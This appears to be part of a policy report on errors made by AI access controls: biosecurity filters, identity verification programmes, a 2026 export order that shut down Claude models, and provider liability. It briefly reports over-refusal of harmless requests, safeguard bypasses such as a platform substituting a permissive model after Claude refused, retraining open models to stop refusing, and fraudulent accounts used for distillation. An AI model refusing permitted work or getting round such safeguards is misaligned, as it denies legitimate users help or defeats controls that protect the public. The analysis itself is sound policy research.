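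AI gives novices much more help with written questions than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models answered about four times as accurately as novices without them. But answering a test question correctly doesn't teach anyone to handle equipment or to notice that an experiment has gone wrong. Some novices in the laboratory also lost time because of bad advice from a model.

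The laboratory trial can't establish how dangerous a miss is today, because its models were more than a year older than Fable 5.2 and its participants had none of the training that the scientists in Anthropic's five cases had. The need for practical skill may also be a weaker barrier than the trial suggests. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes do difficult practical work, though making an explosive requires different skills from growing a virus.

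Anthropic's later assessments are more worrying. The company concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift". For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, it gave biologists with PhDs a planning exercise about a biological catastrophe. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans weren't fully workable, though.

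In September, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next tier of risk, which concerns novel weapons and the replacement of rare expertise. Anthropic already treats its Mythos models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so wrongly answering a dangerous request could still cause harm.

These assessments don't settle the question either, because they measure plans and designs, and nobody tried to carry out the plans. Anthropic's judgment about Mythos 5.1 also relied heavily on a small number of experts, and the company published no outside assessment of the biological risk. The most relevant experiment would be to give experienced biologists a current model and measure how much more they achieve in the laboratory on a safe task. No one appears to have published such a trial.

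*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. That is a reason to take wrongly answered requests seriously, but it doesn't estimate how large the harm would be, which is needed to set a threshold for blocking requests.

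### When a weaker model answers instead

A fallback reduces the loss from a wrongful block because the user still gets an answer. Suppose an honest biologist would value Fable's answer at 10 and Opus's at 8. She loses 10 from a refusal but only 2 from a fallback to Opus.

When a filter diverts requests to a weaker model, such as Opus, both attackers and honest users get that model's help. If Opus gives each group 80% of the help they wanted, diverting a request prevents only a fifth of an attacker's harm and takes away only a fifth of an honest user's benefit. Both amounts are 80% smaller than if the filter refused the request outright, so their ratio is unchanged, and so is the best threshold. A fallback justifies a stricter filter only if the weaker model gives honest users a larger share of what they need than it gives attackers.

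The fallback model surely answers school biology and most health questions well enough, since Opus can explain mitochondria. It is less clear whether it is good enough for advanced research. Opus 5, which now answers the biology questions diverted from Fable, drafted the whole grant application in the orthopoxvirus case in about an hour, including the hypothesis and the experimental design. On one of Anthropic's protein design tests, the newer Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, against 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. If Opus 5 is similarly close, a fallback takes little capability away from either a protein designer or an attacker.

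The fallback to Opus also has drawbacks. After a diversion, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the filter may then fire again because the original question is still there. Developers who build on Anthropic's models have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops without an answer. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, and it charges separately for the Opus answer. It says the charge for blocked requests helps disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards and that biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives, but honest users whose requests are blocked have to pay it too.

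### When another model gives the same answer

Failing to block a dangerous request adds little harm if the same answer is available elsewhere. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make that more likely because users can cheaply retrain them to stop refusing. Some need little retraining; DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all the dangerous questions in SecureBio's test. The anonymous biologist estimates that, because of Chinese models, restrictions on American ones would delay access to frontier abilities by less than a year.

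In the chikungunya case, the researchers reached Claude through a platform whose developers began substituting another company's more permissive model when Claude would refuse a request. The block still had some value because it prompted the investigation. But no company sees the requests of an attacker who switches to a model on his own computer.

Wrongful blocks also do less harm when people can switch models, since an honest biologist can download an open one too. She may have more trouble than the attacker, though, if her employer forbids it or she needs to know that the answers are reliable. If many models answer a question well, blocking it achieves almost nothing and mainly annoys people. The filter matters most for help that only the strongest models can give, where wrongly blocking a request and wrongly answering one both do serious harm.

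As open models improve, a block that withholds a rare ability in June may withhold nothing by the following spring, so a company would have to keep checking its filter against what other models can do. A six-month delay could still help a lot if governments used the time to strengthen other defences. Anthropic also reports that several Chinese labs have trained their models on Claude's answers, and warns that such copying can pass on dangerous biological abilities without the safeguards.

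### The steps between an answer and a weapon

Someone who gets a dangerous answer still has to obtain materials, make the pathogen or toxin, and release it. One barrier is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use.

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of making a sound plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory. His overall chance is 0.2%. If a classifier misses his request and the model's answer doubles his chance of a sound plan, his overall chance rises to 0.4%. If he were certain to get the materials and succeed in the laboratory, the same answer would raise his overall chance from 20% to 40%, so those two barriers make the miss 100 times less harmful.

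If the model helps with every step and doubles all three chances, the total rises eightfold, from 0.2% to 1.6%. AI could weaken screening in particular. Bettelheim and Owens report researchers' warning that some models can design sequences that screening software misses. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, also sees gaps in DNA screening and in the federal rules on risky research. A company that counts on these barriers when it loosens its filter needs to know how well they work.

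Screening offers the least protection against people like the scientists in Anthropic's cases. The bird flu researcher's group probably already had samples of the virus, and the orthopoxvirus application described access to high-containment laboratories. A novice given the same answer would still have to find the material and learn to work with it. If an experienced laboratory intended harm, wrongly answering its request would probably be far more dangerous than wrongly answering a novice's.

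## What do identity checks get wrong when they decide who may use a model?

Because the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, some companies also check who is asking. Bank-style identity checks entered AI policy through proposals for companies that rent out the chips used to train large models, such as Egan and Heim's in 2023. AI developers now run similar checks on people who want a less restricted model.

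### Identity, eligibility and behavior

A programme that "verifies" its users is really trying to answer three questions, and it can get each one wrong in both directions:

| Question | An honest applicant loses access when | A dangerous applicant gets in when |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person who she says she is? | her selfie doesn't match an old passport photo | he uses a stolen document or pays someone to pass the check for him |
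| Is she eligible? | she works alone and has no employer to vouch for her | he registers a company that exists only on paper |
| Will she behave? | her authorised test of a client's network looks like an attack | he is a qualified professional who has decided to commit a crime |

Confirming who someone is and where they work may be little help in predicting how they will use a model. In December 2025, two American security professionals pleaded guilty over a series of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. One had managed the response to such attacks at a security company, and the other had negotiated with attackers on victims' behalf. Both could have shown a genuine passport and proof of a relevant job.

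Identity checks can approve people who intend harm. Any such check would have approved the senior scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory who, the FBI concluded, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before a trial could test that conclusion.

Wrongful rejections also add up across the steps. If each of three steps independently rejects 10% of honest applicants, 27% of them fail at least one. A company that adds a fourth step to catch more impostors will also reject more honest applicants.

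### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, with an invite-only group for researchers who needed more permissive models. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but leaves the standard safeguards on the Astra model. Daybreak Red needs separate approval and reduces refusals on Astra too. An organisation with Red approval can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but needs further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

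An individual who wants Daybreak must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, and gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to get one. At each sign-in, the site sends a fresh challenge, and the key signs it with a secret that never leaves the device. Someone who has stolen only a password can't produce that signature. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify, and neither do two models of key made by TrustKey.

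The hardware key makes it more likely that the person signing in is the one who passed the identity check, but it isn't evidence that this person is honest. It also adds a way to lose access, because a member whose account no longer has a qualifying key can lose approval and have to verify again.

OpenAI has admitted to one technical fault in its verification process. It corrected the fault, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. It didn't describe the fault or say how many accounts were affected. If the fault had let people in without a proper check, some of them may have been ineligible, but removing access from all of them may have wrongly blocked others who were eligible.

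OpenAI's life-science programme admits only institutions with service agreements, not individuals. As of June 2026, an institution requested the application form through its account representative, and OpenAI considered both the intended use and the safety controls. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the model still blocks anything associated with weapons. A biologist at a small college without an agreement is excluded before anyone looks at her work.

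### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic's basic identity check may apply to ordinary users as well as to applicants for special access. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user needs a physical government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and the check usually takes under five minutes. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out student cards, mobile driving licences and temporary paper IDs. Someone carrying a paper replacement for a lost licence may therefore fail, even though her government has her identity on record.

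The security programme asks for much more. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, sets out three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, writing exploits | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids |
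| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An applicant for Defense Access verifies her identity or her organisation's, describes her security work and confirms that certain account protections are in place. Red Team Access requires outside evidence. An established testing firm can qualify with evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been a registered business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, publish information about its services and supply a recent client reference or redacted report. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

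Much of this evidence shows skill. A public credit for finding a serious vulnerability is a good sign that the applicant can do the work, but a skilled criminal might have one too, and would be more dangerous with the model than an unskilled one. The evidence still has some bearing on honesty, since a person with a public reputation has more to lose, and a fake firm would have to survive for a year and hire two certified testers. But it is better at filtering out amateurs than corrupt professionals.

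The rules also exclude some honest people by category. A freelance tester can get Defense Access but can't apply as an individual for Red Team Access, even if she does the same work as a tester at a large firm. She could set up a company, but without one of the stronger proofs, it would need the year of registration and a second certified tester.

Anthropic developed an access programme for biology with the US government. As of November 2026, scientists apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic offers them Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for biology research. Approval in biology or cybersecurity doesn't carry over to the other field, so a security team with the highest cyber tier is still subject to the biology filter.

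Of these programmes, only Anthropic's cyber programme appears to publish target times, and none appears to publish how many applicants it refuses. A target also doesn't show how long applicants actually wait. With a two-day target, most could wait an hour and a few could wait a month. For Daybreak, OpenAI says only that verification itself may be quick and that the final timing depends on a broader review.

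A refusal rate would help, but it would not show how often legitimate applicants are refused. A programme that refuses 30% of applicants might be refusing mostly impostors or mostly freelancers with awkward paperwork. As with the other gates, a company could check by re-reviewing a random sample of refusals. It could also measure how often impostors get through by paying testers to apply with false credentials.

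### How often honest people fail a document check

The US General Services Administration, which runs services for other federal agencies, tested five commercial identity verification products on the public. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed results from 3,991 people who took part between August 2023 and April 2024. Each person used a phone to photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and repeated this for all five products in random order.

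The software had to capture usable pictures, decide whether the document was genuine, match the selfie to the photograph on it and confirm that a live person was in front of the camera. Reviewers checked the submissions by hand to exclude fraud, so a rejection at any step was a wrongful block. The vendors appear under code names:

| Product | Honest people rejected | Margin for comparing groups | Groups outside the margin |
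|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black participants and people with darker skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None |

Even the best of the five products wrongly rejected about one honest person in ten. NIST's guidelines allow face-matching software to reject at most one in a hundred genuine comparisons. A product whose software meets that limit can still turn away ten times as many people, because a blurred document or a failed test for a live face also ends the attempt. NIST had tested the face-matching algorithms used in three of the five products.

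A "None" in the last column is weak evidence of equal treatment. The researchers called a product inequitable only if some group's rejection rate fell outside a margin around the overall rate. Badger's margin was wide enough that it could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another without being called inequitable. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 members, and Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger all rejected this group at rates close to the upper limit but not above it. Hedgehog had no group outside its margin, though it rejected more than half of everyone.

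The real burden could be higher or lower than these rates. The analysis left out people who gave up partway through, who may have struggled most with the technology. But participants never learned whether they had passed, so they had no reason to wipe the lens and try again. If a second attempt failed independently of the first, Marmot's 10.5% would fall to about 1.1%. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because a worn licence or a poor camera would affect both attempts.

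Fatima and colleagues don't report the opposite error, which is how often the products accepted frauds. The testers submitted some known frauds to make sure that no vendor had tuned its product to accept everyone, but without those results, readers can't tell whether Marmot is the best product or only the most lenient. They also can't apply these figures directly to Persona, which checks documents for Anthropic, because the vendors are anonymous and the technology has had more than two years to improve.

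### Alerts and closed accounts in banking

Banks have decades of experience with the other two questions. They identify a customer, record what kind of business she does and watch for transactions that don't fit. When software flags one, an employee decides whether to file a report with the government.

Few of the alerts that banks review lead to an inquiry from law enforcement. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, published a survey of 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. About 96% of the alerts produced no report. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. At those rates, 1,000 alerts would produce very roughly 40 reports and one or two inquiries.

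The trade group wanted lighter rules, and its figures may understate the value of the reports, because investigators can search old reports without contacting the bank that filed them. A dismissed alert is also not a wrongful block in itself, since the customer usually never hears about it. The bank still has to pay someone to review the alert.

Banks sometimes cut off or restrict whole categories of customers instead of assessing each customer's risk, a practice the US Treasury's 2023 strategy calls "de-risking." Treasury names profitability as a primary reason. A charity that sends modest sums to Somalia may take as much work to vet as a large exporter, while earning the bank far less. Small money-transfer firms and charities working in dangerous places are among the worst affected. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American nonprofits that worked abroad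 reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers.

The same economics apply to AI. Reviewing a freelancer's application could take as long as reviewing one from a company with 500 seats, so a developer may save money by serving only institutions with contracts. OpenAI's life-science programme and Anthropic's limits on individuals both restrict access in this way, whatever the companies' reasons. An eligibility rule like this can exclude a scientist even if nobody has made a mistake about her.

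The analogy also fails in other ways, some of which favor AI users. A charity without a bank account may be unable to pay its staff, whereas someone refused a trusted-access tier can still use the generally available models. Other differences make the AI company's job harder. A bank can sometimes freeze money after a suspicious transfer, but an AI company can't take back an answer. Banks can also learn what to look for from many confirmed cases of fraud. A company screening for people who would misuse biology has almost none to learn from, so it can't readily tell whether its questions predict misuse.

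### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They were collecting answers to train their own models on, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers reached Claude through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

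The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, a number a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic found the operation by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A check that examines one applicant at a time would have missed these patterns.

But the case doesn't show how well a strict identity check works, because ordinary accounts didn't require the vetting that trusted access does. Requiring a passport and a live selfie for each account would have made opening 24,000 of them much more expensive but still possible, since a reseller can pay real people to pass the check and then send other people's requests through their accounts. A hardware key doesn't stop this either if the owner willingly signs in.

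Anthropic's figure includes only the fraudulent accounts it caught. Nobody can calculate either error rate without knowing how many fraudulent accounts it missed and how many honest accounts it closed during the search.

The chikungunya researchers described earlier also reached Claude through another company's platform. Anthropic's cyber programme now tries to prevent this kind of indirect access. An approved firm needs separate permission to use its access for clients. Those clients may receive only finished work or use a limited product that doesn't let them direct the model. As of October 2026, firms couldn't yet apply to offer products in which customers prompt the model themselves. These limits make it harder for an unvetted person to use a vetted firm's access, but they also prevent honest security start-ups from selling some useful products.

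### What one wrongly approved user can do

An attacker who passes an identity check gets a less restricted model for months, while one who gets a dangerous request past a filter gets one answer. Suppose 10,000 people apply for trusted access, ten of them malicious, and the check rejects 15% of the honest applicants and 80% of the malicious ones. It would then approve about 8,490 honest people and two attackers.

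The eight rejected attackers still have the ordinary model, as they would without the programme. The programme's harm is therefore the additional damage that the two approved attackers can do with fewer safeguards, and its benefit is what 8,490 honest people gain. It is worthwhile if one attacker's additional damage is less than the gain to about 4,250 honest users. That seems plausible for a tier that helps defenders analyse malware. For a tier that helps with dangerous viruses, the damage from a single attacker could outweigh the convenience to any number of honest users, though their gain might also include a vaccine.

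Both companies reduce this risk by monitoring people after approving them. Anthropic's terms prohibit some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and allow it to withdraw access at any time. OpenAI keeps some blocks in place for Daybreak members and may still send a request to a weaker model. The companies therefore still rely on classifiers that read a user's requests to judge whether she will behave, and these classifiers make the errors described in earlier sections. Both companies warn that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked.

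### What the order of 12 June 2026 required

The largest wrongful block so far attributed to an identity problem came from a government order. Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

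The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of either model, including to foreign employees in its own American offices, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the requirement applied to every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. An American using Fable at home in Ohio wasn't the target, but to serve her lawfully, Anthropic had to know where she was and whether she counted as foreign.

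The government gave two related reasons. An official told Axios that another company had claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, and that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

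Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon researchers got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. If so, the order prevented very little harm that wasn't already possible. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

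### Why Americans lost access too

On the evening of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable the models for everyone "to ensure compliance". On 30 June, Anthropic added that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

This is the company's own account, but the sign-up process makes it credible. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the registration form didn't ask for nationality and that users can easily fake their location with a virtual private network. Blocking foreign internet addresses would also have missed foreign nationals living in the United States, whom the order expressly covered.

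A quick document check wouldn't have shown who was allowed access. An American driving licence generally doesn't show citizenship, and a foreign passport doesn't prove that its holder was barred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order used a definition of "foreign" that excludes lawful residents. A permanent resident with an Indian passport was therefore entitled to access. Anthropic would have needed immigration papers from some users and a way to check them.

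Business customers were even harder to check, because when a company builds Claude into its own software, Anthropic sees requests from the company's account and may not know which employee sent them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned such companies that they might themselves have to control access by foreign staff and contractors, including access through automated agents that pass requests along.

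Everyone therefore lost Fable because of the combination of the deadline, the penalties and the difficulty of checking nationality. With several months, Anthropic could have asked users for proof of nationality and restored access to those who provided it. If the rule had tolerated a few mistakes, the company could have relied on billing addresses and customers' declarations. But even if this method had sorted 99.9% of 100 million users correctly, it would have left 100,000 errors, and any foreign user among them could have put the company in breach. Shutting everyone out carried no comparable legal risk. Banks that close whole categories of accounts are responding to a similar imbalance.

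The explanation is weaker for Mythos 5, because only a small number of vetted partners had it and Anthropic could have telephoned them. Even so, each partner, and Anthropic itself, would have had to separate its foreign employees from its American ones that Friday evening.

The government's first concession avoided the problem by checking organisations instead of people. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to listed entities "and their foreign national employees", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A foreign engineer at a listed company could now use Mythos 5, but an American at an unlisted one still could not, and Fable stayed offline for everyone.

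Lawyers also doubted that the order was valid. The Commerce Department had previously advised that remote use of software in the cloud isn't an export, and Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the order was invalid, Anthropic had no legal duty to sort its users by nationality, but it couldn't safely wait for a court to rule.

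Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day, giving foreign users access again. What made this possible was not a nationality check but a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique and which did so in more than 99% of cases, along with the company's commitments about working with the government. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, which affects programmers of every nationality.

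Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter lifting the controls reserves the government's right to impose the requirement again and sets no criteria for doing so. Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer interprets as a response to the order. If Anthropic collects this data, it could respond to a second order by cutting off only the users its records class as foreign, which would include any Americans and permanent residents who were misclassified.

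## Who ends up paying for each error?

When Anthropic switched Fable off for everyone in June, the company avoided a legal penalty, and its American users lost a model they were entitled to use. The errors of all three gates fall mostly on people other than the provider:

| Gate and error | Who suffers | How large the harm is, and whether anyone can undo it | Does the victim know? | What the provider pays |
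|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age gate, wrongful block | Adults in the teenage version | Usually small; a selfie or an ID often fixes it | Only if they notice the change | Some cancelled subscriptions |
| Age gate, miss | Minors in the adult version | Usually small, but in rare cases a death | The family may find the conversations later | Lawsuits, investigations, headlines |
| Biosecurity filter, wrongful block | Biologists, and patients who need their results | From minutes to weeks of work; nobody can give back lost time | The biologist usually does, the patients don't | Lost custom from a small group |
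| Biosecurity filter, miss | Anyone an attack reaches | Almost always none; at worst, mass death | They may never learn that a model helped | Usually nothing; after a disaster, perhaps the whole company |
| Identity check, wrongful block | Honest applicants, especially those without an institution | Months without the better model; a new application may fix it | They know of the refusal but often not the reason | A lost sale |
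| Identity check, miss | Targets of the approved user | Can be large, and a victim can't recall stolen data | They see the attack but rarely the tool behind it | Investigations and tighter government control |

How much a provider pays depends little on the size of the harm. It pays most when a court can identify a victim and read the conversation, which happens mainly when a chatbot harms a minor. A patient whose treatment arrives a year late will never sue, and neither will the victims of an outbreak if nobody discovers that a model helped cause it.

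### The provider's own cost ratio

The right threshold depends on R, the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a wrongful block, with everyone's costs counted. A company that looks only at its own accounts uses a different ratio. If it bears a share m of the harm from misses and a share w of the harm from wrongful blocks, it will act as if the ratio were

R × m / w

A company that bears the same share of the harm from misses as from wrongful blocks will set the right threshold, even if that share is tiny. If a miss by an age gate does 8 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the gate should restrict anyone with more than an 11% chance of being a minor. But if the company bears 20% of the harm from misses and 5% of the harm from wrongful blocks, it will act as if a miss were 32 times as harmful and restrict anyone above 3%. With the shares reversed, it would restrict only people above 33%.

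In a catastrophe, the provider's share of the harm, m, is capped because a company can't lose more than it has. If an outbreak does $5 trillion of damage and the provider is worth $500 billion, it bears at most a tenth of the harm. Fear of lawsuits could therefore make the same company's age gate too strict and its biosecurity filter too loose. But the biosecurity filter would still be too strict if the company bore less than a tenth of the harm from wrongful blocks.

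### What a miss costs

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, including to parents. They also allege that it collected children's data without taking proper steps to find out which users were children. If courts accept that second claim, a company could be liable for a weak age gate even if no child was physically harmed.

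Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 earlier lawsuits against AI companies, most of them about ChatGPT, over suicides, mass shootings and other harms. In September, people who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed 30 more.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's classifier flagged the alleged shooter's account for violent content eight months before the shooting. The company closed the account, but she opened a second one. The plaintiffs fault OpenAI for not telling the police, and they allege that its public relations side overruled its safety staff, which OpenAI denies. A correct flag can thus become evidence that the company knew about a danger.

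Reversing a block is risky too. In the California case Doe v. OpenAI, a woman alleges that the company banned her stalker's account for activity involving mass-casualty weapons, upheld the ban on appeal, then restored the account the next day and apologised to him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's accounts suspended until a later hearing, although he wasn't a party and couldn't argue his side. A reviewer who knows of these allegations has a reason to leave a doubtful ban in place.

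Courts have not yet decided how much providers owe. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Other companies have paid to end cases. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that the chatbot company Character.AI and its partner Google settled a suit over a 14-year-old's suicide in Florida and similar suits in three other states.

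Visible safeguards help companies in court. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes a defamation case that OpenAI won in Georgia partly because the judge took its extensive work to prevent false answers as evidence that it hadn't been negligent. This gives companies a good reason to build filters, but also a reason to choose filters that would impress a judge even if they get in the way of virologists' work.

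### What a wrongful block costs

A blocked user can cancel but can rarely sue, because terms of service usually let a provider restrict what it offers, and a lawyer would cost far more than one lost answer is worth. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 statute, also protects online services from many suits over what their users post. Under paragraph (c)(1), nobody may treat a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Paragraph (c)(2) protects a service that restricts material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", but Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* explains that this protection is narrower because it covers only good-faith removals.

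Social media companies have used Section 230 to defeat lawsuits by users they banned. In *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2024) describes an artist who told a federal court in California that X had suspended seven of his accounts without warning, even though he had not broken its rules. He lost, although X had allegedly used an AI system to pick an account to suspend, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The influencer Andrew Tate also lost a suit over his removal from Instagram. The judge's reasons included Section 230, free speech protections and Instagram's terms of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Court Junks Andrew Tate's Lawsuit Against Meta After He Was Banned*.

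A chatbot's refusal fits Section 230(c)(2) less well, because the provider is withholding its own model's answer rather than another person's post. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that (c)(2) assumes a platform is moderating someone else's content, so it probably doesn't cover what a company's own system generates. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) predicts that results will depend on the facts of each case, and no court had ruled at the time. A ban based on a user's prompts looks closer to the social media cases, since the user wrote the prompts. But Section 230 matters only if the blocked user has a valid claim, and most don't.

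The law gives providers less protection against suits over misses. Quinn Emanuel found that plaintiffs in chatbot cases mostly sue over negligence or defective design, claims that may not involve Section 230 at all. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to let Meta use Section 230 at an early stage to defeat a claim over fraudulent adverts that its AI had allegedly helped to write. The judge also rejected the argument that only software had reviewed the adverts, because Meta had chosen to use software. He dismissed the case in June on other grounds (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

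Even a provider with a good defence may now pay more to use it. A federal appeals court ruled in August that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects the ruling to make lawsuits longer and costlier. If defending a suit costs $12 million and an average subscriber brings in $240 a year (both invented figures), avoiding the suit is worth as much to the company as keeping 50,000 subscribers for a year.

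### Collateral censorship and competition

Legal scholars call the likely result collateral censorship, which Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, defines as a private intermediary suppressing other people's speech to avoid liability for it. The operator of a message board gains almost nothing from any one comment but could lose a lawsuit over it. If the law makes the operator liable for defamation, the operator will delete a true report of a company's wrongdoing along with a false rumour. The report's writer would have taken more risk to publish it, because she cared about it.

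Wu's limit on the theory seems to exclude chatbots. Wu thinks a company that is the original speaker should face a speaker's ordinary liability, and an AI provider's own model composes the answer. But the limit exists because an original speaker gets the benefits of speaking, and an AI provider doesn't get most of them. It collects the same subscription fee whether its model helps design a vaccine or a birthday card, so its incentives are closer to the message board's.

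Competition, by contrast, pushes companies to loosen the gate, because a customer who keeps hitting a filter can leave, which raises w. Blocking a harmful request may also only send the customer to a competitor, so each company has a reason to answer it even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

The evidence doesn't fit either theory neatly. In RefusalBench, GPT-5.5 refused far more of the harmless prompts than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 did, although all three developers face the same American courts and compete for many of the same customers. Fear of lawsuits is also a poor explanation for biosecurity filters, because the suits described above concern suicides, violence, defamation and fraud, not pathogens. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2024) treats as an open question whether the worst answers that safety testers look for, such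 as instructions for an atomic bomb, create any liability for a developer. A company that blocks biology prompts anyway probably fears a catastrophe, or what governments would do after one.

Providers also compete harder for some users than for others. Programmers are numerous and pay well, so a provider will notice if they leave. Virologists are few, and losing all of them might not show up in the quarterly results. The same company could therefore block too few requests in its large markets and too many in its small ones.

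Economists have tried to make such predictions precise. A model described in The Laboratorium (2023), the blog of the law professor James Grimmelmann, can produce either too much moderation or too little. *Foundations for Platform Liability*, an article on online platforms, disputes two common beliefs: that liability must have harmful chilling effects, and that market incentives are enough to make platforms police bad actors. For AI gates, that leaves the shares m and w to be measured case by case.

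### The comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators face the same pair of errors. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, the injured patients can be identified, and their doctors can often trace the injury to the drug. If it delays a good drug, more people die of the disease, but nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. Say 10,000 people a year have a disease and a new drug would save 1% of them. A year's delay kills 100 people, but each family knows only that the drug had a 1% chance of changing the outcome.

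Drug regulators have more to fear from approving a drug too soon than too late. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) became a national hero in the early 1960s for withholding approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Officials rarely get that kind of recognition for approving a good drug a year earlier.

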